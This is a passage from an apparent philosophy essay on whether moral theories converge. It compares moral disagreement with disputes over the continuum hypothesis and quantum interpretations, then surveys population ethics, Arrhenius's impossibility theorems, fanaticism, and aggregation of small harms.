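- **Pressure to conform.** Countries that share their neighbors' values find it easier to trade and avoid war. Britain pressed many countries to give up the slave trade. In 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

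These explanations weaken Huemer's argument from coincidence. Opponents of slavery also helped to start the campaign for women's rights, and independence movements borrowed ideas from one another. If the changes were connected in this way, one cause might explain many of them. Conformity is less useful for explaining how the changes began, because it does not explain why Britons first turned against a profitable slave trade. Moral argument probably played a part. But an anti-realist can accept that too, since people can extend principles they already hold to groups they had excluded, whether or not the principles are objectively true.

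We also judge the past by modern values, so we should expect history to look as if it has been moving toward them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Anyone who thinks this is a grave wrong will see less progress overall. Factory farming also suggests a limit to whatever has driven past improvements, since farmed animals cannot protest and organize for themselves as enslaved people and women could.

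Even if Huemer is right, he has shown convergence only in moral verdicts. He counts nearly every ethicist today as a liberal, including Kantians and utilitarians. Two centuries of growing agreement about slavery and equality have not brought these two groups closer to agreeing on a theory.

### What to expect from better reasoning

Chalmers thinks that all seven of his explanations may be partly correct. If so, improved reasoning would remove some causes of disagreement and leave others in place. This is what each explanation would lead us to expect if it were the main one:

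| Main cause of disagreement | Verdicts if reasoning improved greatly | Theories if reasoning improved greatly |
|---|---|---|
| There is no moral truth | Converge where people share attitudes | Stay divided, unless people share their deepest attitudes |
| Secular ethics is young | Converge over generations | Converge too, perhaps later |
| Human minds are poorly suited to philosophy | Converge among far more capable reasoners, if there is a truth to find | The same |
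| Non-moral facts, self-interest and religion | Converge on many public controversies | Change little |
| Temperament and training | Converge if these distort judgment, but not if they supply basic values | The same |
| Professional rewards for dissent | Change little until the rewards change | The same |
| Philosophers drop settled questions | Converge on old questions while new disputes replace them | Converge if a reliable method appears |

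## Disagreement in mathematics and physics compared

Like moral philosophers, mathematicians and physicists disagree about fundamental questions, such as which axioms to accept and what quantum mechanics describes. Few people conclude from this that there are no facts in mathematics or physics, so some moral realists argue that moral disagreement is no reason to deny moral facts either.

### The companions in guilt argument

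Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument. Applied to mathematics, it has three steps:

1. If lasting disagreement showed that there are no moral facts, it would also show that there are no mathematical facts.
2. There are mathematical facts.
3. So lasting disagreement does not show that there are no moral facts.

Christopher Cowie and Rach Cosker-Rowland, who edited a collection on such arguments, note that even successful ones have limits. This one would show that an argument like Mackie's contains a mistake, but not what the mistake is. Someone who is sure that disagreement rules out moral facts can also accept the first step and conclude instead that there are no mathematical facts.

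Some philosophers defend that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement mentions Hartry Field, who thinks that numbers do not exist. In the PhilPeople results, 42% of philosophers leaned toward denying that abstract objects exist, and 38% leaned toward accepting them. The second step is safer for physics, since 72% leaned toward realism about science.

The first step is the main point of dispute. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, remarks that physics and mathematics have plenty of crazy but consistent views, and that it is hard to see these as refuting realism about either subject. But a few eccentrics are not comparable to a three-way split among moral philosophers. Leiter thinks that lasting disagreement about foundations distinguishes moral theory from mathematics, at least in degree. *Moral Disagreement, Anti-Realism,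 and the Worry about Overgeneralization* also concludes that the companions in guilt reply very likely fails. To judge this, we need to know what mathematicians and physicists disagree about.

### Axioms and the continuum hypothesis

Every mathematical proof starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof. They can derive almost all of modern mathematics from a short list of axioms about sets, known as ZFC. One of these axioms is that for any set there is another set containing all its subsets.

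The most famous question these axioms leave open concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. But in the 19th century Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the numbers we can write as decimals, including endless ones) than whole numbers. Given any list of decimals, we can construct a new one that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. The new number is not on the list, so no list contains every real number.

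Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, David Hilbert put the hypothesis first on his list of problems for the 20th century and failed to settle it himself.

Two results explained why. In 1940 Kurt Gödel described a restricted universe of sets in which all the standard axioms hold and the continuum hypothesis is true, so the axioms do not imply that it is false. In 1963 Paul Cohen invented a technique called forcing, which enlarges a universe of sets, and used it to show that the axioms can also hold when the hypothesis is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the harder half in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*. So unless the axioms contradict one another,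 no human or machine, however good at finding proofs, can prove or refute the hypothesis from them.

Settling the continuum hypothesis would take a new axiom, and set theorists disagree about which to adopt. *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (Jonas, 2019) describes the main candidates. Hugh Woodin hopes to show that all sets belong to one orderly structure, "ultimate L", in which the hypothesis is true. Stevo Todorcevic and Justin Moore think this restricts the universe of sets too much. They prefer axioms based on forcing, and the strongest of these, "Martin's maximum", implies that the hypothesis is false.

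History may also have influenced which axioms mathematicians regard as basic. Joel David Hamkins argues in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024) that mathematicians could easily have accepted the continuum hypothesis as one of them. The hypothesis allows them to pin down a single system of infinitesimals, or infinitely small numbers. If they had come to see such a system as essential to mathematics, they might have regarded the hypothesis as essential too. If Hamkins is right, set theorists' beliefs about the hypothesis resemble Jane's belief about eating meat, which she could easily have lacked.

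The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value, meaning that it is definitely true or definitely false. Of the 478 who answered, 37.7% leaned toward yes and 28.7% toward no. Another 632 skipped the question or did not know enough about it. Most respondents were not set theorists, so these figures are weak evidence about the hypothesis itself. But they do show that philosophers are less inclined to believe in a fact about the hypothesis than in moral facts, which 62% accepted.

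### Clarke-Doane's comparison

Justin Clarke-Doane argues in *Moral Epistemology* (2014) that our mathematical beliefs are no better justified than our moral ones. A proof only shows that a theorem follows from axioms, and anyone can choose some moral axioms and derive conclusions from them. So although mathematicians are commonly thought to have proofs that moral philosophers lack, those proofs have a special status only if their axioms do.

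Many axioms of mathematics are not self-evident. The axiom of replacement, for example, states roughly that if we exchange each member of a set for some other object, the results also form a set. It implies that there are extremely large infinities, which is not obvious. Clarke-Doane thinks the axiom is plausible because it lets mathematicians prove other things they believe. On his account, they use reflective equilibrium, as moral philosophers do.

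Some experts also doubt or reject axioms that most of their colleagues take for granted. George Boolos was not convinced that every set has a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson denied that every natural number has another one after it. Nobody disputes that 1 + 1 = 2, but Clarke-Doane replies that only people who reject moral claims altogether dispute that burning babies for fun is wrong. These shared beliefs do little to establish a general theory in either field.

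Dissenters like Nelson are rare, but Clarke-Doane answers that we should count only people with a view about which axioms are true. Most mathematicians have no such view, because they are interested in what follows from the axioms. He says disagreement is notorious among those who do have one. He adds that religion and self-interest distort moral opinions far more than opinions about sets, so realists about mathematics cannot blame these influences for the disagreement.

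This is a fair way to count, but Clarke-Doane gives no figures, and his most striking examples are individual dissenters. If nearly all the experts accept that every number has a successor, they hardly have to suspend judgment because of one dissenter, just as diners don't have to because one friend calculates an odd share of the restaurant bill. By Cosker-Rowland's standard, the three-way split over moral theory is much more troubling than Nelson's doubts about arithmetic. The comparison is stronger for the continuum hypothesis, because set theorists are divided on it.

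Gilbert Harman argued that observations in physics indirectly support mathematics, because physicists rely on it to explain what they observe, whereas nobody needs moral principles to explain an observation. Clarke-Doane replies that observation supports at most the mathematics that physicists need, which probably does not include the axiom of replacement. The most disputed parts of set theory may therefore get no more support from observation than moral principles do.

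### Many universes of sets

So far, the comparison seems to help moral realists. If experts can disagree about axioms even though there are facts about sets, they can disagree about moral principles even if there are moral facts. But realists about mathematics have another way to explain disagreement about axioms.

Mathematicians once asked whether Euclid's parallel postulate was true. The postulate implies that through any point not on a given straight line, there is exactly one line parallel to it. Mathematicians then found consistent geometries with many such parallels, or none. Physicists can still ask which geometry fits physical space, but in pure mathematics each geometry is true of its own kind of space.

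Hamkins thinks that set theory is like this. His view, known as pluralism, is that there are many universes of sets, all equally real, and that mathematicians can make the continuum hypothesis true or false by moving from one to another. *Formalism 25* (2025) compares the hypothesis to a switch that they turn on and off. If Hamkins is right, Woodin and Moore can both describe sets correctly, because they are describing different universes.

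Pluralists need not treat all of mathematics this way. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) discusses Peter Koellner, who thinks that arithmetical questions have definite answers but leaves open whether the continuum hypothesis has one. Clarke-Doane also exempts arithmetic in his *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), where he adds "myriad variations on other structures" to the old saying that God created the integers.

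Jonas argues that moral realists cannot explain moral disagreement in the same way. Suppose Peter thinks that people who murder for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks that they should be imprisoned for life. If each is right only relative to a culture or set of values, then moral truth depends on people's attitudes, which realists deny. Realists must therefore say that at most one of them is right. People also use moral judgments to decide what to do together, and a court cannot both execute a murderer and let him live. Jonas concludes that mathematical disagreement is compatible with realism in a way that moral disagreement is not.

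Not every set theorist accepts pluralism. Woodin believes that the continuum hypothesis has one right answer, and even under pluralism he and Hamkins cannot both be right about that. Jonas replies that pluralism only has to be a coherent option for realists about mathematics. Her reply shows that these realists have an extra way to explain disagreement, but it does not explain why Woodin's colleagues disagree with him. If he is right, his position is much like that of a moral realist.

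Clarke-Doane asks in *Objectivity in Ethics and Mathematics* what would happen if pluralism were true of ethics, so that every consistent moral theory was true of its own properties. Pushing the heavy man off the footbridge would be wrong in the Kantian's sense and right in the utilitarian's, and both properties would be equally real. The bystander could know all this and still not know whether to push. A set theorist who learns that both versions of set theory are true can stop asking which is correct, but the bystander still has to decide whether to push.

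Clarke-Doane concludes in his *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) that practical questions are objective in a way that mathematical ones are not, because they require a single answer. But he thinks they can require one only because facts do not settle them. This conclusion is at odds with the moral realists' hope that moral facts would settle what to do. Clarke-Doane argues that moral realism is no worse justified than mathematical realism, but he is an anti-realist about the questions that matter most in ethics.

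A realist can reply that ethics is not like geometry, and that there is only one property of wrongness, or only one that deserves our attention. Clarke-Doane would then ask what makes that property special, and another fact about it might leave the bystander just as undecided. *The Normative Pluriverse* criticizes how he presents the problem but offers an improved version that still challenges an important form of realism about what we ought to do.

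### What quantum mechanics describes

Physicists describe an electron with a wavefunction, which they calculate from an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. They use the wavefunction to calculate the probability of finding the electron in each place. When electrons pass through two slits, they build up a pattern on the far side that fits waves going through both. Yet physicists detect each electron in only one place. Schrödinger's equation describes how the wave spreads but does not explain why a measurement has a single result. Physicists can therefore agree on every calculation and disagree about whether the wave is real, whether it suddenly collapses, and where the electron was before they measured it.

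In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published papers involving quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a conference marking the theory's centenary. More than 1,100 replied. The report, reprinted as Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, gives these figures for the interpretations they favored:

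| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | An unobserved particle has no definite properties, and measurement gives it some | 36% |
| Epistemic theories | The wavefunction describes what we know, not the physical world | 17% |
| Many worlds | The wave never collapses, and every possible outcome happens in some world | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
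| Spontaneous collapse | The wave sometimes collapses by itself | 4% |
| Relational theories | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

They disagreed just as much about more specific questions. On the wavefunction, 36% said it represents something real, 47% said it is only a useful tool, and 8% said it describes subjective beliefs. They split evenly, 45% to 45%, on whether there is a boundary between the quantum world and the everyday one. Specialists did not simply agree with the majority, since only 20% of those who had worked on the foundations of the subject or on philosophy chose the Copenhagen interpretation. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the answers down by career stage and finds a variety of views in every generation, so the dispute does not seem to be ending as older physicists retire.

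Fewer than one in ten of the people invited to the survey replied, and those who care about interpretation were probably more likely to reply. Still, physicists look about as divided over quantum mechanics as philosophers are over moral theory. This seems to be the parallel a moral realist needs for a companions-in-guilt argument.

Many physicists draw an anti-realist conclusion about the questions they dispute. Of those asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31% said yes, 14% said no, and 48% said the question was meaningless. Those who called it meaningless could still believe in electrons and in the results of experiments. An anti-realist about moral theory could similarly say that slavery is wrong but that there is no further fact about whether Kant or Mill correctly explained why.

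Physicists are also cautious about the interpretations they favor. Only 24% thought theirs was correct, and the others considered it merely adequate or useful in some circumstances. If moral philosophers held their theories this tentatively, Wedgwood's reply to Leiter would be right, and moral philosophers would disagree less than they appear to.

### What the experts share

Most mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Intuitionists are one exception, because they reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. They therefore do not accept that something exists just because assuming its nonexistence leads to a contradiction, and they require a method for finding it. But an intuitionist and a classical mathematician can agree that a theorem follows from given axioms by given rules, even if only one of them believes the theorem.

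Physicists who disagree about what an electron is still predict the same pattern in the double-slit experiment, and they can test that prediction. Experiments can also rule out interpretations. In the 1960s John Bell proposed tests whose results have since shown that particles cannot both have definite properties before measurement and be influenced only by their immediate surroundings. Spontaneous collapse theories alter Schrödinger's equation, so further experiments might confirm or refute them. In *Nature*'s survey, 58% thought that experiments would help to decide between the interpretations.

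Moral philosophers agree on many verdicts, including ones about slavery and same-sex marriage. A comment on the blog Leiter Reports (2015) understates this agreement as "a few almost degenerate propositions", such as that it is wrong to make innocent people suffer purely for one's own pleasure. Many moral philosophers also accept some rules of reasoning, such as Hare's requirement to judge like cases alike.

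These verdicts test moral theories less decisively than predictions test theories in physics. When a physical theory predicts one pattern and the detector records another, physicists first check the equipment, but if the result holds up they blame the theory. When utilitarianism implies that the bystander should push the heavy man, critics treat this as evidence against the theory, while some utilitarians treat the reluctance to push as a bias. The two sides disagree about the data as well as the explanation. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) argue that the search for mathematical axioms differs from science in the same way, because scientists agree on the observations that their laws have to fit and mathematicians' intuitions are not comparable data.

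Kantians and rule consequentialists who agree on a verdict but explain it differently resemble physicists who interpret quantum mechanics differently. The resemblance ends when moral philosophers reach different verdicts. A physicist who prefers the many-worlds interpretation builds the same computer chip as one who prefers the Copenhagen interpretation, but a surgeon who accepts act consequentialism may have a reason to kill a patient that a Kantian surgeon does not.

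### Open questions and disputed ones

In 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed, without giving a proof, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The question stayed open for more than 350 years. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a colleague found a gap in it, and Wiles acknowledged it. He and Richard Taylor repaired the gap the following year, and mathematicians agreed that the question was settled.

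Fermat's problem was open in the sense that nobody had the answer but everyone agreed on what would count as finding it. A question is disputed when people give conflicting answers and also disagree about what would settle it. The continuum hypothesis was open until 1963. Since Cohen's result, it has been disputed, because mathematicians have to choose an axiom to settle it and do not agree on how to choose.

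AI systems proved several long-open conjectures in 2026. They needed no view about what sets really are, because mathematicians or proof-checking software could verify each step. Their success shows how far better reasoning can go where people agree on how to check the result. It is much weaker evidence that the same systems could choose the right axioms for set theory or settle the dispute between Kant and Mill.

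Many moral disputes contain open questions, such as whether the death penalty deters murderers or whether a given moral theory contradicts itself. A better reasoner with better data could answer these questions, and people on both sides would often have to accept the answers.

The dispute over which moral theory is true looks more like the one over the continuum hypothesis. Suppose a Kantian and a utilitarian each have consistent beliefs, and we list every moral premise they share. Neither theory can follow from that list, because the holder of the rival theory consistently accepts everything on it. Gödel and Cohen used the same kind of argument to prove that the standard axioms of set theory don't settle the continuum hypothesis. Gödel described a universe of sets in which the axioms hold and the hypothesis is true, and Cohen described another in which they hold and it is false.

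Nobody has proved that both moral theories are consistent with everything their defenders believe. If Hare's argument or Parfit's succeeds, the dispute was an open question all along, and Kantians had overlooked the answer. The objections to both arguments suggest otherwise, because a Kantian can consistently reject a premise of each.

Mathematicians sometimes settle disputes about axioms without a proof. When Ernst Zermelo stated the axiom of choice in 1904, prominent mathematicians objected to accepting that certain sets exist without a way to construct them. Most mathematicians now use the axiom routinely, largely because so much useful mathematics depends on it. Moral philosophers could come to accept a principle in the same way, but they would first have to agree on which of its consequences count in its favor, and a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about that in the footbridge case.

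## Whether the theories stay together in extreme and unprecedented cases

Kantians, contractualists and utilitarians agree that it is good to cure malaria and wrong to keep slaves. They developed their theories by thinking about cases like these, which affect from a few people to a few million. Their agreement may not extend to choices about trillions of people, or about kinds of minds that do not yet exist.

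In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains why by comparing theories of welfare to curves that pass through the same few points. For example, the formulas y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same results when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but when x is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 5,050. The theories of welfare that have become popular are those that fit common judgments about everyday cases, so we would expect them to agree about those cases. They can still differ enormously about cases that nobody had in mind.

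### Scarce goods and optimized lives

Philosophers have three main accounts of what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only good and bad experiences, while preference theorists count getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists also count goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. All of them would recommend much the same help for a poor family today, such as medicine, money and schooling.

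MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in their Forethought essay that this agreement among moral theories will probably break down. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people with different goals can pursue them together while both are scarce. Once everyone has plenty, and technology can shape minds for a chosen purpose, people have to decide which goals health and wealth should serve. A life designed for pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any wishes left to satisfy, while one designed to satisfy preferences might fulfill every wish but contain little pleasure. Beyond some point, improving a life by one of these standards could make it worse by the other.

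An objective-list theorist would think that a universe of blissful "happiness machines" lacked almost everything of value. A hedonist might think a universe of art, friendship and achievement was a terrible waste if the same resources could have produced far more bliss. These two could work together for a century, curing diseases and ending poverty, before they faced a choice where pursuing one ideal ruled out the other.

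Much of this dispute is among utilitarians, but it affects other theories too. Contractualists, for instance, cannot compare people's burdens without some view of what makes a life worse.

### How many people there should be

Moral theories also disagree about population size. Compare two worlds, with welfare measured so that zero is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it:

| | Small world | Vast world |
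|---|---|---|
| People | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Welfare of each person | 100 | 0.2 |
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average welfare | 100 | 0.2 |

For any population of people with excellent lives, total utilitarians must think that some much larger population is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Average utilitarians prefer the small world, but their view faces an even worse problem, as Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) point out in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* Suppose the small world will grow either by 100 million people in torment, with a welfare of −100, or by 10 billion people with a welfare of 10. Adding the people in torment lowers the average to about 98, while adding the others lowers it to 55. Average utilitarians must therefore prefer to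 add the people in torment, which Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

Many people would rather say that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, but this leads to a contradiction. If adding a billion people with wonderful lives leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and so does adding a billion people with barely good lives, then the two additions are equally good. But surely adding the people with wonderful lives is better.

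Contractualists have trouble because their theory depends on people's objections. If we choose the small world, the people who would have lived in the vast one never exist, so they can't object. If we choose the vast world and it contains none of the people who would have lived in the small one, its inhabitants can't say that they would have been better off in the small world. Nobody can object to either choice, so neither seems wrong. A contractualist could allow objections that don't belong to anyone in particular, as Parfit proposed, but would then have to decide which world is better, either by choosing between totals and averages or by finding another ranking.

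Some of these disagreements are about the real world. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had stayed at four or more children per woman instead of falling below that in the late 19th century. Most people have never thought of the move to smaller families as a moral question, but a total utilitarian might see it as an enormous loss, while an average utilitarian might see no loss.

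### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids all these results. Parfit had already noticed how hard it is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and a stronger version of his argument goes from the small world to the vast one in steps:

1. Start with the small world. Raise everyone's welfare from 100 to 101, and add 90 billion people with a welfare of 1. This seems to be an improvement, since everyone who already existed is better off and the new people have lives worth living.
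2. Now give all 100 billion people a welfare of 12. This also seems to be an improvement, because it removes the inequality and raises total welfare from 1.1 trillion to 1.2 trillion.
3. So 100 billion people at 12 are better than 10 billion at 100.

Two more rounds of this reasoning, with suitable numbers, lead to 10 trillion people at 0.2. Anyone who wants to avoid that result has to reject one of the improvements or deny that "better than" is transitive.

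The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has turned such arguments into formal proofs. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he showed that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, used a condition that is harder to give up, one that rules out what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Total utilitarianism leads to this conclusion. For example, a world with 10 billion people in torment at −100 and 11 trillion people at 0.2 has a total welfare of 1.2 trillion, so total utilitarians must prefer it to the small world, where everyone has an excellent life.

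The theorem has five conditions, which are roughly these:

- If everyone in one population is equally well off, and better off than anyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.
- Giving enough people very good lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one person slightly better off.
- Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
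- For at least some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding people whose lives are worth living.
- For at least some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates the condition about excellent lives, and average utilitarianism violates the one about bad lives. Moral philosophers usually try to eliminate theories by finding counterexamples, but this cannot settle the dispute because every theory has a counterexample. Philosophers have to decide which of their own judgments to give up.

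Some philosophers avoid the theorem by denying that a finite series of slight losses could turn an excellent life into a terrible one. They can then hold that no number of barely good lives is as valuable as one excellent life. But they have to explain where the gap in the series is, and why nobody could have a life in it.

Others no longer reject a theory for implying the Repugnant Conclusion. Twenty-nine researchers, most of them philosophers and economists, published a joint statement in 2021, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, that the difficulty of avoiding the conclusion is no reason to think ethics incoherent, and that a theory's other features matter and might be decisive.

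Their reasons differed, as they had for the members of the research ethics commission. Some of the authors think that strong arguments support the Repugnant Conclusion. Some distrust our intuitions about it, since nobody can picture such large numbers and we may imagine ourselves as members of whichever population we are judging. Others doubt that "a life barely worth living" has a clear enough meaning. The statement neither endorses nor rejects the Repugnant Conclusion. The authors do agree about method, but their agreement leaves more theories in contention because it removes a common reason for dismissing total utilitarianism.

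### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people, more than 100 million times as many as are alive today. If you multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them, the gamble is worth a million lives and the certain rescue only a thousand. Most people would still save the 1,000, because anyone who gambles will almost certainly let them die for nothing.

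Contractualists can agree with most people here. If we compare claims one at a time, each of the 1,000 has a much stronger claim than any of the 10¹⁸, because each of the 1,000 would lose a certain rescue, while each of the 10¹⁸ would lose only a one-in-a-trillion chance of rescue. Utilitarians who maximize expected welfare have to choose the gamble.

Refusing such gambles is harder to justify than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives you 100 years with a probability of about 0.998, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1%, so each one looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the number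 of years on your ticket has 50,001 digits, but the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly get no extra life.

Every theory about the value of gambles therefore has at least one of these unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** however good a certain benefit is, and however small the chance of a bigger one, the gamble is better if the bigger benefit is big enough.
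- **Timidity:** in some cases, no increase in a benefit, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** a series of improvements can end with something no better than the starting point.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running and will save 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of a fault whenever it runs, in which case it will save 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second modification raises the number saved without a fault to 100,000 and lowers the number saved with a fault to 998. After 1,000 modifications, the machine saves nobody if there is a fault, and has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people. If each modification is an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original. Timid theorists have to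 deny that the final machine is better in some cases of this kind.

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable outcomes can be. The value of helping people here may then depend on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that ending extreme poverty could have only trivial value just because things went very well in remote galaxies long ago.

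*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept recklessness, partly because intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. For example, jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

Wilkinson also argues that opponents must either deny that one gamble stays better than another when we multiply all the amounts of value in both by the same number, or accept that a negligible benefit can be better than an astronomical one because its probability is higher by an arbitrarily small amount. The problem affects average utilitarians too, since they could face a tiny chance of a world in which everyone lives blissfully for an enormously long time.

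Wilkinson shows that refusing every such gamble has unwelcome consequences, but so does accepting them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on reckless theories, any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, is better than any finite benefit for certain. Two utilitarians who agree about every ordinary rescue can therefore disagree about whether to save the 1,000.

### Many small harms

In Scanlon's best-known example about adding up small harms, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to stop the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if they wait, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching, because no single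 viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

Suppose that missing 15 minutes is one-millionth as bad for each viewer as the hour of shocks is for Jones. If nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian must free him when 10,000 people are watching a local match, but must leave him there when more than a million are watching. The contractualist agrees with the utilitarian about the local match but not about the World Cup, although Jones's situation is the same in both.

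Contractualists face a version of the devil's offers. Many of them let numbers count when harms are nearly equal in seriousness, so preventing slightly less intense pain for a thousand people may matter more than preventing Jones's pain. But then preventing still milder pain for a million people may matter more than that. If the series continues long enough, it ends with preventing mild disappointment for a vast number of football fans, which by transitivity may matter more than preventing Jones's pain. To avoid leaving Jones in pain, contractualists must either find a step at which a slight reduction in severity matters more than any increase in numbers or deny transitivity.

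### Infinite worlds and digital minds

The universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many happy people. Adding a million happy lives to an infinite total leaves it infinite, so someone who ranks outcomes only by total welfare would have no reason to save a million people. Ranking outcomes by average welfare does not solve the problem, because the average of an endless series can depend on the order in which we count.

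Even a small chance of an infinite outcome causes trouble. In Wilkinson's main example, you have $2,000 to give to charity. You can buy bednets that will certainly save one person from dying of malaria, or fund research into computers made from an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Anyone who maximizes expected total welfare has to fund the research, however small the chance. Kantians can prohibit murder without adding anything up, but they also believe we have a duty to help others, so they too need a way to choose between the charities.

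According to MacAskill, people could one day design digital minds that enjoy serving their owners and never complain. If these minds have experiences, a hedonist might approve, while a Kantian might think it wrong to own them however happy they are. Giving them full rights could also cause disagreement, because they could multiply quickly and outvote humans. Anyone who thinks human values are especially important would see that as a disaster. Digital minds might also make it possible to create something like the vast world of barely good lives.

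### What the Triple Theory inherits

Rule consequentialists cannot avoid these disputes, because they must rank outcomes to choose the best rules. If one rule would lead toward the small world and another toward the vast one, total and average utilitarians will choose different rules. They may also disagree about rules for risky research, or about when to interrupt a broadcast.

Parfit's Triple Theory includes rule consequentialism, so it needs a ranking too. He defines the best outcome as the one people have most impartial reason to want, but this does not supply a ranking, because people disagree about which of the two worlds that is. Each ranking gives a different version of the Triple Theory, and Arrhenius's theorem implies that any complete version violates at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions.

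The Kantian part has a further problem. It requires principles that everyone could choose, but principles about having children help determine who "everyone" is. If "everyone" means only the people who will exist whatever we choose, the theory leaves out most of those affected. If it means everyone who might exist, each of them may have a personal reason to choose principles under which they are born, and no principles could satisfy them all. Parfit would have to say that their impartial reasons are strong enough to let them choose principles under which they never exist, which makes his argument depend even more on the disputed ranking.

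### Reasons to expect less divergence

Disputes about population may matter less in practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warned that the choice between promoting total and average welfare would greatly affect climate policy. Arrhenius and colleagues reply that, given the facts about climate change, every theory might favor the same policy. They also argue that some rankings satisfy versions of Arrhenius's conditions that apply only to populations up to a certain size. If no real choice could involve larger populations, policymakers could ignore the impossibility theorems. Zuber and colleagues note that theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion may agree in every feasible case with theories that avoid it.

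This is a good reason to expect agreement about many policies in the near future, but a weaker reason to expect it in the distant future, because new technology could make much larger populations possible. MacAskill estimates that we or our descendants could in principle reach 20 billion galaxies.

The impossibility theorems are also a form of progress. Philosophers of any school can check the proofs, and those who accept them know that any theory of population must violate at least one condition on a short list. This narrows the options, though philosophers can still reject different conditions.

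An upper limit on value would bring the theories closer together in some cases. Suppose that saving lives, however many, can never be worth more than saving a billion lives is worth now. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸ people is then worth at most a thousandth of a life, so a utilitarian can join the contractualist in saving the 1,000. People would also have less reason to fight over which excellent future to aim for. In an illustration by MacAskill, a flourishing society that never leaves our solar system has 80% of the value of the best feasible future if value has a limit, but only 0.01% if it does not.

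But a limit on value would not settle the dispute over the two worlds. If value rises toward that limit as total welfare increases, the vast world is still better than the small one, though by less.

MacAskill adds that people who accept a limit can disagree about how to apply it. One method sets separate limits on the value of good things and the badness of bad things. Suppose a flourishing solar system gets halfway to the upper limit, and an equally bad one gets halfway to the lower limit. If a civilization spreads across 10²² stars and one part in 10²² of what it produces is bad, the bad parts add up to a whole solar system's worth, enough to cancel half of the greatest value the good parts could have. Another method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, so the bad parts hardly matter. At small enough scales, both methods amount to roughly the same addition and subtraction,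 so judgments about ordinary cases give little help in choosing between them.

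## Whether differently trained language models reach the same moral verdicts

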